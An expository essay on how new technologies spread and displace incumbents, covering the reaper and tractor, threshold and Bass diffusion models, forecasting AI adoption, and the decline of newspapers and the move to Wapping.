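David objects that profit varied between neighbouring farms too. Farmers who wanted the full benefit of hybrid seed had to buy fertiliser and control more weeds, and some had to dig wells. They also needed enough cash or credit to buy new seed after a bad harvest. These requirements qualify Feigenbaum and Gross's description of hybrid corn as an innovation that needed no dramatic change in farming. A well-informed farmer who couldn't meet them could reasonably have stayed with the old seed.

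### The reaper

Obed Hussey sold his first mechanical reaper in 1833, but the first wave of popular demand came only in the mid-1850s (Olmstead 1975, *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*). According to the Richmond Fed, the traditional explanation is that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain and raised wheat prices.

In 1966 David proposed that most farms had been too small for a reaper to cover its cost. If a reaper costs a farmer 24 dollars a year and saves 60 cents of wages on each acre, it breaks even at 40 acres. If higher wages raise the saving to 80 cents, it breaks even at 30. In the Midwest, wages rose relative to the price of reapers, which lowered the break-even acreage, while farms grew larger. David estimated that the break-even acreage exceeded the average grain acreage by about 21 acres around 1850 and by only about 5 acres a few years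 later.

The weak point is the assumption that each farmer bought a reaper alone. In *Beyond the Threshold* (1995), Olmstead and Rhode found that a surprisingly large number of early buyers had small farms. Farmers used local markets and cooperative arrangements to share reaping services, so two neighbours with 20 acres each could together reach a threshold of 40. This is strong evidence that farm size was not the main obstacle. Wages may still have mattered, because neighbours who shared a reaper had to save enough on labour to pay for it. The reaper also improved, as David acknowledged in 2003.

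### The tractor and the case against friction

Economists often attribute slow adoption to frictions, such as ignorance or a lack of credit, that stop people from making profitable investments. The farm tractor looked like a good example. Its quality-adjusted price fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little afterwards, but adoption sped up only after 1940. One earlier study estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

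Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* reproduces the tractor's slow, S-shaped spread without such friction. In their model, farmers can rent as much tractor time as they like and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. The rent includes the value a tractor loses when newer ones become cheaper, so farmers who rent still pay for using the technology early. With actual prices, wages and interest rates as inputs, the model closely tracks the number of tractors between 1910 and 1960.

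In the model, changes in tractor quality and farm wages explain most of the pattern of tractor adoption. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farming with horses took more labour than farming with tractors, so its cost depended heavily on farm wages, which halved between 1930 and 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. The model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages stay at their 1910 level. If quality stays at its 1910 level instead, the model predicts far fewer tractors than farmers actually had, especially after 1940.

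This is the strongest argument that a long lag doesn't prove people are making mistakes, but the close fit is less impressive than an accurate forecast would have been. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and they used the historical record they were trying to explain to estimate how easily tractors could replace horses. They also used five-year averages of prices and wages, which smooth the predicted path. And they took improvements in tractors as given, so frictions among manufacturers could still have caused some of the delay.

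Quality also included the range of jobs a tractor could do. Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors spread rapidly in the few uses they suited. Wider adoption came only after manufacturers made tractors that could handle more crops and tasks.

### When adoption depends on other people

A farmer could save money with a tractor whether or not anyone else owned one. In other cases, people decide partly based on how many others have already acted. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on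 until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have acted by step t, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

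The process stops when F(r) = r. For a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, Granovetter calculated that about six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just above. The slightly wider spread gives the crowd enough people with low thresholds to keep the process going.

A forecaster therefore can't predict adoption from average enthusiasm, or safely work backwards from adoption to enthusiasm. Even knowing the whole population's thresholds may not be enough to predict adoption. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%. In 51% of these crowds, at most one person riots. He suggested that the same family-planning programme could succeed in one village and fail in another with nearly identical preferences. His paper did not test this on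 real data.

The extreme sensitivity comes partly from treating thresholds as exact. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020) simulated people who occasionally act too early or fail to act when their threshold is reached. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, probably because someone who acts early can fill a gap that would have stopped everyone else. Chance early action can also start a cascade in a group where no one would otherwise go first. An observer would then see a long period of inactivity followed by a sudden surge, even though what people wanted had not changed.

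### Network effects and critical mass

Some products also have a network effect, which means they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Telephones and messaging services are examples. Besides its high price, the Picturephone had the problem that its owners could make video calls only to other people who had one.

Critical mass is the level of adoption above which further growth sustains itself. Suppose a messaging service is worth $50 a year to each person if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer people do. If it costs $10 a year, joining is worthwhile only once 20% of people use it. Below that level, users have a reason to leave, and above it, everyone else has a reason to join. It can therefore be stable for nobody to use the service or for everybody to use it. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* identifies the possibility of multiple stable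 outcomes as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling's work on such models.

Now suppose that 12% of people are enthusiasts who will use the service at any price. With that many users, the service is worth 6 a year to everyone else. Nobody new joins as the price falls from 10 to 7, but once it drops below 6, everyone has a reason to join. Someone who studied the response to the earlier price cuts would have concluded that price didn't matter.

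### Telling the mechanisms apart

In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2016) worked out how different mechanisms would shape the adoption curve if people can differ in almost any way. The useful quantity is the growth rate of the log-odds of adoption, which is constant on a logistic curve.

| Why people adopt | What the curve can look like |
|---|---|
| They know about the technology but are slow to act | New adoptions decline from the start, so there is no S-curve |
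| They meet an existing user or hear of it from outside (the Bass model's assumption) | The log-odds grow ever more slowly, and adoption cannot accelerate beyond 50% |
| Enough others have adopted | The log-odds can grow faster and faster, and adoption can accelerate beyond 50% or stall early |
| They have seen enough evidence that it works for others | The log-odds can grow faster and faster, and adoption can accelerate beyond 50% |

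Suppose adoption goes from 1% to 2%, 5% and 14% in successive years. The log-odds rise by 0.70, then 0.95, then 1.13. In Young's model, simple contact between users and non-users can't produce increases that grow like this, however much people differ. But his models leave out falling prices, and independent buyers could produce the same figures if the price fell faster each year.

The test also needs good data, because two curves can look nearly identical on a chart even when only one is compatible with contagion. Young assumes that people meet at random in a large population, which is rarely true of firms in an industry. Young also says the method is no substitute for data on individuals. Maps may not settle the question either, because Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, found that economic differences between adopters can produce much the same pattern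 of spread across a region as social influence.

Records of individual adopters are more informative than total sales. If adoption depends on an adopter's own costs, its timing should follow that adopter's size, wages and prices, even when no neighbours have adopted. If it depends on other people, similar adopters should adopt at different times depending on what those around them have done, and adoption could keep rising while prices and wages stay the same. Records of who bought reapers revealed the weakness of the farm-size explanation, which total sales could not have done.

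## What does the Bass model explain, and can it predict a takeoff?

On a logistic curve, nobody adopts unless somebody else already has, so the formula can't explain where the first users come from. The marketing researcher Frank Bass addressed this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by assuming that some people buy regardless of what others do. His model became one of the most popular ways to forecast sales of new products.

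### From a hazard rate to a curve

Bass assumed that the hazard rate of adoption rises in a straight line with F, the share of eventual users who have already adopted:

hazard = p + qF

The coefficient p covers people who act on advertising, news or their own judgement, and q covers the influence of existing users. New adoption is the hazard times the share who have not yet adopted:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

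With p = 0, this is the logistic equation with q in place of r. To solve the full version, take the ratio (p + qF)/(1 − F). Its logarithm rises at a constant rate of p + q, just as the log-odds do on a logistic curve. The ratio equals p at launch, when F is zero, so at time t it equals p·e^((p+q)t). Rearranging for F gives:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

If q is larger than p, new adoption peaks when F reaches (q − p)/(2q), which is a little under one half. The ratio equals q at that moment, which gives the date of the peak:

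t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If p is larger than q, sales fall from launch onward. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as an example.

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combined 213 applications from 15 articles. The average values were p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The table compares a product that has these values with one that starts much more slowly.

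| | Adopted by year 5 | By year 10 | By year 15 | Peak of new adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 33% | 81% | 97% | Year 6.2 |
| p = 0.001, q = 0.5 | 2% | 23% | 79% | Year 12.4 |

The second product looks like a failure after five years, yet more than half of its eventual users adopt it between years 10 and 15. The low p is the main cause of the long wait, and the high q is the main cause of the steep climb. Cutting p from 0.001 to 0.0001 would delay the peak by 4.6 years but hardly change the shape of the climb.

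Bass called people who adopt independently "innovators" and the rest "imitators", but an innovator in this sense can buy late. In *Statistical Model for the Diffusion of Innovation and Its Applications*, Liu (2002) derives the average wait before adoption as ln((p + q)/p)/q, which is 6.9 years for the first product. Multiplying the wait by p gives the share of users who adopt independently, which is 21% for the first product and about 1% for the second.

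In real data, q may reflect something other than imitation. More users can also attract complements, such as smartphone apps, and a falling price can produce a similar curve even if buyers decide independently. A high estimate of q means adoption sped up as the product spread, for whatever reason.

### The colour-television forecast

Bass found that the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well in historical data on eleven consumer durables. Fitting a curve to sales that have already peaked is much easier than forecasting, so his prediction that colour television sales would peak in 1968 was a better test.

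Others were more optimistic. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million sets in 1967 and thought they could rise further. Sales fell short of that, levelled off in 1968 and 1969 and dipped in 1970, much as Bass had predicted. From 1971, however, they climbed well past the peak he had forecast. His forecast was useful for planning to the end of the decade, but a manufacturer who relied on it for the 1970s would have built too few factories.

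Ward also reported that shortages of labour, materials and tubes were holding down production in 1966. The Bass model has no term for supply, so it treats customers who can't get a set the same way as people who don't want one yet.

### Two futures for the same early sales

A forecaster has to estimate p, q and the eventual number of buyers, m, but can learn very little about m from early sales. Suppose one product has a market of 10 million buyers, with p = 0.011 and q = 0.48, and another has 40 million, with p = 0.003 and q = 0.40.

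| End of year | Total buyers, small market (millions) | Total buyers, large market (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| 15 | 9.7 | 30.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 38.4 |

At the end of each of the first six years, the totals are within 5% of each other, and ordinary errors in sales data could easily hide the difference. But the first product will peak in less than two years and the second in about six. A forecaster who chose the wrong curve would predict either a quarter of the eventual market or four times its size.

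Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the errors tend to be in the same direction. The estimated market size, m, is often close to the number of people who have already bought, so the model repeatedly predicts that growth is nearly over. In data on twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the number of adopters went with a rise of about 5% in the estimate of m, a fall of 10% in q and a rise of 15% in p.

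They then simulated data from a true Bass process, so the model was correct for the data, and the estimates still drifted. In realistic conditions, the standard method could underestimate the market size, m, by 20% and overestimate the imitation coefficient, q, by 30%. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) reports that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is, so a forecaster can't simply add a quarter to the estimated market size.

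The model's forecasts of when sales will peak are unreliable too. Heeler and Hustad (1980) applied the model internationally in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables* and found that it was unstable with limited data and systematically underestimated the time to peak sales.

These problems ease as more of the curve becomes visible. Liu fitted the model to the first generation of IBM mainframe computers, using data that ran to the end of their growth. Estimates of the market size from four methods agreed to within about 1%, although the estimates of p still ranged from 0.015 to 0.039. But Bass, writing with Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller in 1990, acknowledged that by the time there are enough observations for reliable estimates, it is too late to use them for forecasting. Lilien and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the market size separately, for example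 from a survey of what people intend to buy.

### Borrowing the curve of an older product

A product has no sales data before launch, so forecasters often take p and q from similar products. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested this on 21 consumer electronics products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones, using 23 older products as analogies. They measured the average error in the annual sales forecasts as a percentage of each product's mean annual sales.

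| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own best-fitting curve, known only afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best of the older products, known only afterwards | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3% |
| The most similar older product | 64.9% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69.0% or 103.1%, depending on the source |

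Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Averaging several products helped, but using more than five or six added little. Goodwin and colleagues gave every method a market size worked out from later sales, so a real forecaster would probably do worse.

The first row suggests that the shape of the curve accounts for a fairly small part of the error. Most of the error came from not knowing which curve a product would follow. The newer products also had a higher q than the older ones, even after allowing for their shorter records, so forecasters who relied on past products underestimated how fast the newer ones would grow.

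### What happens before a takeoff

The Bass model does not describe a takeoff in the sense of a sudden jump in sales. Its annual sales grow at a rate of q − p − 2qF, so percentage growth is fastest at launch and slows after that. With average values of p and q, sales cannot grow by more than 42% a year. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that sales of new household durables rose by more than 400% on average at takeoff. The Bass model could produce a fivefold rise in one year only if q exceeded 1.6, about four times its average.

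Muller and Peres, in *Innovation Diffusion*, attribute the mismatch to the model's assumption that everyone is connected and that people start influencing one another immediately. In practice, this influence takes time to develop. Researchers have often hidden the problem by starting their data at the takeoff. A forecaster who applies parameters from such data to a newly launched product will expect the peak years too soon. Kohli and colleagues found that products with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower p, which suggests that some of the early obstacles persist after launch.

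Golder and Tellis needed a rule for dating the takeoff, because going from 1,000 sales to 3,000 means less than going from a million to two million. They set a threshold for percentage growth that is higher when the previous year's sales were small. The takeoff is the first year in which a product's growth crosses that threshold. The rule gave the right year for more than 90% of their products.

For 16 products launched after the Second World War, takeoff came an average of six years after launch, when 1.7% of the market had bought the product and the price had fallen to 63% of its launch level. Products launched before the war took 18 years on average. Many takeoffs happened near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100, but these prices are not adjusted for inflation, and a dollar was worth much more in 1950 than in 1990.

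They then modelled the hazard rate of takeoff, using each product's price, market penetration and year of launch. The expected error was 1.9 years for predictions made at launch and 1.2 years for those made a year ahead. That is accurate enough to help plan a factory, but the sample included only successful products, so a manager can't use the model to decide whether to wait for a takeoff or give up.

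The link with price is also hard to interpret. A price cut can start a takeoff, but firms may also cut prices because they expect one, and rising sales can lower costs and therefore prices. Golder and Tellis acknowledge this weakness. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) add that the number of firms entering a market also matters, and that earlier studies treated entry and prices as if nothing else in the market affected them. Prices of turbojet engines rose in the early years because quality improved greatly, so a forecaster watching for a price drop would have missed that market.

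Muller and Peres's review of later work across countries reports that entertainment products take off sooner than household appliances, and that takeoff comes earlier in cultures more comfortable with uncertainty. The wait also tends to be shorter in countries where a product is launched later, probably because buyers can see how it has done elsewhere. A study of 12 product categories found that newer generations of a technology take off sooner but then spread at about the same speed. The shorter wait was due to the passage of time rather than the change of generation, so a company can't hasten takeoff just by relabelling an upgrade as a new generation.

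### What the basic model leaves out

Researchers have relaxed most of the model's assumptions, as Lilien and colleagues and Muller and Peres describe.

| Basic assumption | Extension |
|---|---|
| The number of potential buyers is fixed | The market grows with the population or as prices fall |
| Price and advertising have no separate effect | Changes in them speed up or slow down the hazard |
| The product does not improve | Each new generation attracts new buyers and upgraders |
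| Nobody buys twice | The model adds replacement purchases |
| Nobody stops using it | Users can leave or switch to a rival |
| No other product matters | Adoption depends on the spread of a complement |
| Everyone can influence everyone | Simulated people influence only their contacts |

*Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (1994), by Bass, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain, adds price and advertising to the model by multiplying the whole hazard by a factor x, which depends on how fast price and advertising are changing. If each 1% fall in price speeds up adoption by 2%, and the price falls by 10% a year, then x is 1.2 every year, and the data fit an ordinary Bass curve whose p and q are both 20% too high. This explains why the basic model can fit well without any information about prices. It also means that if prices stop falling, adoption will suddenly slow by a sixth, and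 no one could have predicted this from the earlier curve.

Abandonment can change the outcome more drastically. Let U be the share of people who currently use a product, and let a share c of them stop each year, with the option of coming back:

dU/dt = (p + qU)(1 − U) − cU

With p = 0.001, q = 0.5 and c = 0.2, use levels off at about 60%, even though nearly everyone eventually tries the product. If c rises above q, use never gets beyond a few enthusiasts, because people leave faster than they recruit others. In both cases, data on first purchases would be a poor guide to how many people keep using the product.

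The share of buyers who adopt after the peak also depends on how people are connected. In the basic model, it is slightly more than half. Muller and Peres cite a study in which it was as high as 75% in networks where a few people have very many contacts, so far more growth may remain after the peak than the standard curve suggests.

Each extension makes the model harder to estimate from the same data. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to make the model more flexible, the estimates for six innovations drifted more as new data arrived. Extensions are most useful when a forecaster has separate evidence about the factor the basic model leaves out, such as records of cancellations or a known schedule of price cuts.

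### Fitting the model to AI

Researchers have published little that could be used to forecast AI use from a Bass curve. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes the literature on AI diffusion as underdeveloped and lists only a handful of quantitative studies. One applied the Bass model to AI patents, which measure invention rather than use. Another found that adoption at an American university was 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks, but one university is limited evidence for such a precise ratio. The study that came closest to a real test used an epidemic-style model and data on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

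*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) proposes that users adopt AI agents in three phases. They first try a novel chatbot, then get help inside the software they already use, and finally delegate whole tasks. This is a plausible account of how a product might change as it spreads, and the basic Bass model can't represent such changes. But a model with a separate phase for each change has more parameters to estimate, and there are only a few years of data so far to estimate them from.

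The American survey figures, 45% of adults using AI two years after ChatGPT's release and 62% after three and a half, are too few to determine a Bass curve. At least two very different curves pass through both points. One has a ceiling of 65%, p = 0.19 and q = 1.25, which means that people strongly influence one another and growth is almost over. The other has a ceiling of 84%, p = 0.385 and q = 0, which means that people don't influence one another and about a quarter of the eventual users have yet to start. The first curve gives a forecast of 65% for May 2028, and the second gives 74%. More frequent surveys would help to separate them, but both forecasts would still rest on the assumption that AI itself stays the same.

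Results also depend on who is in the sample. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that the share of students using AI for academic work at one liberal arts college rose from 9.4% before spring 2023 to 82.7% in autumn 2024. Between July 2023 and February 2024, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose only from 18% to 23%. A curve fitted to the student data would have badly overestimated how fast AI was spreading among adults in general.

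The student figures come from a single survey that asked current users when they had started. The 6% who had tried AI and stopped count as never having adopted it, so the series could not have shown a decline. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) instead counts a household as an adopter if anyone there has ever used ChatGPT on a home computer. This is sensible because people who stop may have moved to a phone app or another chatbot, but it means this series can't fall either. Neither series could show the kind of abandonment that would lower the ceiling on adoption.

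Even an accurate count of the companies that have adopted a technology would leave out growth in how much they use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which analyses data from the business version of ChatGPT, describes adoption as only the beginning of deployment.

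## Why do incumbents hold on for years and then fall quickly?

The number of people using a new technology is a poor guide to how its established rivals are doing. American newspapers earned more from advertising in 2005 than in any year before or since, according to Pew Research Center's *Estimated advertising and circulation revenue of the newspaper industry*. Craigslist, a website where most people could post classified ads for free, was already ten years old. By 2009, the newspapers' advertising income had fallen 44%.

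### What keeps an incumbent in place

An incumbent that has already paid for its equipment can stay in business by covering only its running costs, as some steam-powered factories did after electric motors arrived. In the 1980s, Fleet Street was the centre of London's newspaper industry, and some of the presses still in use there dated from 1913, according to *The Wapping Dispute*, a short history by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation.

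Customers have sunk costs too. Suppose a new supplier would save a customer 20 a year, but moving would cost 50 in new software and training. A customer who expects to need the service for only two years should stay. Contracts slow the incumbent's losses further. If all of a firm's customers decide today to leave, but they are on three-year contracts that expire at an even rate, the firm will still collect five-sixths of its normal revenue over the next year.

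The old technology may also improve under threat. Gas companies kept many customers after electric lighting arrived because the incandescent mantle, invented in the 1880s, produced several times as much light from the same gas.

Laws and labour agreements can protect an incumbent even when its product has stopped improving. Many American states require official notices to appear in a newspaper, and Poynter (2010), a journalism institute, listed legal notices among the few kinds of classified ad still doing well. In Britain, as Blissett explains in *Fatally Divided?*, every national newspaper had a closed-shop agreement until 1986, so only current union members could fill a vacancy in its print works. The unions also decided how many people worked on each shift.

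### How a small loss of revenue can remove all the profit

Take a firm with revenue of 100, fixed costs of 70, and variable costs equal to 20% of revenue. Its profit is 10. At any revenue R, the profit is:

profit = R − 0.2R − 70 = 0.8R − 70

This reaches zero when R is 87.5, so losing 12.5% of revenue removes all the profit. In general, the share of revenue a firm can lose before its profit reaches zero is its profit margin divided by (1 − v), where v is variable costs as a share of revenue. A firm with the same profit of 10, but fixed costs of 20 and variable costs of 70% of revenue, could lose a third of its revenue. Interest on debt acts as an extra fixed cost, so if the first firm also owed interest of 6 a year, it could lose only 5%.

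Suppose the first firm's revenue falls by a steady 3% a year.

| Year | Revenue | Profit | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | |
| 1 | 97.0 | 7.6 | −24% |
| 2 | 94.1 | 5.3 | −31% |
| 3 | 91.3 | 3.0 | −43% |
| 4 | 88.5 | 0.8 | −73% |
| 5 | 85.9 | −1.3 | Loss |

Customers leave no faster in year 5 than in year 1, but lenders and shareholders see a profitable firm start losing money. The firm can postpone the losses by cutting fixed costs or charging its remaining customers more, but either step may drive more customers away.

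A growing market can hide the problem for even longer. If an incumbent's market share drops from 60% to 55% in a year when the market grows by 10%, its revenue still rises by nearly 1%.

### Newspapers and classified advertising

In 2000 classified ads for jobs, cars, homes and second-hand goods brought American newspapers $19.6 billion, about 40% of their advertising revenue. That was 5.1% more than the year before, according to HispanicAd's *Ad Spending In Newspapers Hit $48.7 Billion In 2000*. Craigslist was five years old but had served only the San Francisco area. It covered 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008.

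The following figures combine Pew's totals with the newspaper industry's own data on classified ads.

| Year | Classified advertising ($ billion) | All other advertising, including online ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19.6 | 29.1 | 48.7 |
| 2007 | 14.2 | 31.2 | 45.4 |
| 2008 | 10.0 | 27.9 | 37.8 |
| 2009 | 6.2 | 21.4 | 27.6 |

Newspapers lost more than a quarter of their classified revenue between 2000 and 2007, but total advertising fell by only 7% because other kinds grew. The early losses also had a less worrying explanation, the 2001 recession. An article on the recruitment news site Onrec quoted an estimate from around 2002 that the internet had caused only about 20% of the downturn in classified ads. In the same article, Deutsche Bank analyst Peter Appert expected the next peak in job advertising to be lower than the last. He was right, but his prediction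 was hard to test until a full business cycle had passed.

It was hard to predict newspapers' sudden decline from their profits. Newsosaur's *Fat newspaper profits are history* (2008) reports that operating earnings before interest, tax and depreciation averaged 27.3% of sales from 2000 to 2007 and were still 24.6% in 2007. If variable costs were 20% of revenue, a fall in revenue of about 31% would have wiped out the 2007 earnings. Combined advertising and circulation revenue then fell by 32% in two years.

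After cutting costs, many newspapers could still cover their running costs, but owners who had borrowed heavily to buy them could not pay their debts. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers* (2016) found that five of nine listed newspaper companies made a net profit in 2007 and none of eight did in 2008. *Not dead yet* (2012), which examined company reports from the United States and Canada, found that all eleven listed chains made a profit every year from 2006 to 2011. The counts probably differ because net profit is calculated after interest and write-downs on newspapers that the companies had bought at high prices.

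Newspapers also charged loyal readers more. Weekday circulation fell from 55.8 million copies in 2000 to 24.2 million in 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Service Annual Survey Shows Continuing Decline in Print Publishing Revenue* (2022). Over the same period, Pew's estimate of circulation revenue rose from $10.5 billion to $11.1 billion, partly because it began to include digital subscriptions.

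Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used Craigslist's arrival in different counties in different years to separate its effect from the internet's other effects. After Craigslist arrived, local newspapers cut about 6% of their newsroom and management jobs on average. Papers that had employed a classified-ads manager, a sign that they relied on such ads, cut 14%. Mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30%, but the number of newspapers did not change significantly. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, found that papers more dependent on classified ads also cut their ad rates more.

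These effects are well established but much smaller than the industry's whole decline. Specialised job, car and property sites also took customers, and the 2007–09 recession followed. Newspaper job advertising fell by nearly two-thirds between 2008 and 2009 alone. Poynter's analyst expected some of it to return by 2011 as the economy recovered, but newspapers' total advertising revenue stayed near its 2009 level until 2011 and then declined to $9.6 billion in 2020.

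The survivors have since diverged. The New York Times added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Katz's *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (2026). In the same quarter, revenue at USA TODAY Co. fell 7.4% from a year earlier, mainly because of its print and commercial businesses, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

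### Four kinds of trigger event

Trigger events differ in what they change, and this affects what a forecaster should watch.

| What the trigger changes | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative costs | Craigslist opens a free local site | Local newspapers lose classified revenue and cut jobs |
| The ability to coordinate | Workplaces close in spring 2020 | Office workers and their clients move to video calls together |
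| Legal permission | British laws of the early 1980s restrict picketing and sympathy strikes | Rupert Murdoch moves his newspapers to Wapping without the print unions |
| Beliefs | In May 2023 the head of the study-help company Chegg says ChatGPT is hurting sign-ups | Chegg's shares fall by almost half in a day |

Most events belong in more than one row. For example, the pandemic also changed managers' beliefs about working from home, and Murdoch needed much more than a change in the law.

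### The move to Wapping

In the mid-1970s, British national newspapers still set type in metal on machines of nineteenth-century design. Electronic typesetting would let journalists enter their own articles, so the papers would no longer need compositors to retype them. American newspapers were already making the change.

In the London Review of Books in 1986, a former planner of such systems described two failed attempts to bring them to Fleet Street. Union members voted down one plan, under which the unions would have accepted the technology in return for retraining, pensions and voluntary retirement. The other plan, for the more serious papers to build a shared printing works and face the unions together, failed because their owners could not cooperate.

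Times Newspapers then tried alone to cut staff and let journalists enter their own copy. This led to a stoppage of about a year, and the unions won in 1979. They had even stopped the Times from being printed in Frankfurt. Blissett writes that the owner, Thomson, settled so that it could sell the papers, which Murdoch bought.

Murdoch assembled what Thomson had lacked. He equipped a plant at Wapping, two miles from Fleet Street, and told the unions it was for a new evening paper. According to The Independent, he brought in American computer specialists, hired lorries so that rail workers could not block deliveries, and recruited maintenance staff with the help of the electricians' union. By then, new laws had also made it much harder for unions to picket in large numbers or call out workers at other companies.

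On 24 January 1986, 5,500 employees of Murdoch's News International went on strike. The company dismissed them and printed its papers at Wapping. The print unions continued their action, which was now unlawful, and the High Court seized their assets. The unions gave up after 54 weeks. The TUC says that 670 new printers did the work of 6,800 people on Fleet Street. That reduction reflects overstaffing as well as better machines. The Morning Star, a left-wing daily, reports that computers were typesetting every national paper by the end of 1987 and that another 10,000 people lost their jobs.

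The technology and the unions were largely the same in both attempts at the Times. The equipment had been available for about a decade, so a forecaster who watched only its quality would have had no reason to predict 1986 rather than 1979. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new laws, because the plant, the lorries and the owner had also changed. Blissett notes that many historians think the unions could not have won in 1986 whatever they did, but he argues that personal hostility among their leaders contributed to the defeat.

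Metal type would probably have disappeared even without the confrontation at Wapping. According to the same London Review of Books article, West German employers and unions reached a general agreement on new technology after a short conflict, and Dutch newspapers spread the change over several years with plenty of retraining. Wapping determined when and how harshly British printers lost their jobs.

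### Working from home after 2020

Many office workers could have done their jobs from home well before 2020, but an employer that switched alone would have had trouble because clients and colleagues elsewhere still expected to meet in person. When governments closed workplaces, employers had to switch at the same time, so remote work passed critical mass without any of them having to go first.

The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis have tracked remote work through monthly surveys. Americans worked about 7% of paid days from home in 2019 and about 60% in May 2020. The share had settled at 28% by mid-2023 and was still around a quarter in 2025.

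*Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021), which drew on surveys of more than 30,000 Americans, gave several reasons why remote work would outlast the pandemic. Most people found that working from home went better than they had expected. They had bought equipment and spent time learning to use it, and the stigma had faded. During the pandemic, people had built many of the complements that remote work had lacked, and they had no reason to discard them afterwards.

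Schools used similar video software during the same shock, but most American children returned to classrooms full-time within about two years. Young children need an adult in the room, and most parents had to work. Schools also provide meals and company, which families could not easily replace. An earlier shock, the 1973 oil crisis, moved little office work into homes because home computers and fast data connections did not yet exist. The American engineer Jack Nilles promoted "telecommuting" at the time, but hardly anyone took it up.

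### Job losses in recessions

Recessions can trigger change because reorganising costs firms less in lost sales. Suppose a firm must take staff away from production to introduce a new system worth 35. In a boom, it would lose sales worth 50, so it keeps the old system. In a slump, it would lose only 20, so it makes the change.

American employment data fit this idea. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2012) studied routine jobs, such as clerk, salesperson and machine operator, in which people follow well-defined procedures. The number of these jobs per adult fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. The revised version of the paper reports that 88% of the fall happened during three recessions and the six months before and after each one, which together make up only about a fifth of the months.

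Before 1990, routine jobs lost in recessions came back. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009 they did not, and total employment kept falling for 17 to 23 months after output had begun to recover. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that if routine jobs had rebounded as they used to, total employment would have started rising within five to seven months. Factory closures explain only part of the pattern, since manufacturing accounted for 37% of the lost routine jobs.

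The result does not depend on researchers' judgement about which jobs are routine. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Gaggl and Kaufmann, 2015) used a statistical model to sort occupations by how their employment moved over the business cycle. This produced nearly the same two groups and showed a break around 1990. After that, routine jobs stopped growing in expansions, and their rate of decline in recessions almost doubled, from 0.7% to 1.3% a quarter. But timing alone can't show that technology was responsible. Gaggl and Kaufmann cite work by Foote and Ryan, who attributed the slow recoveries to large shocks to the whole economy.

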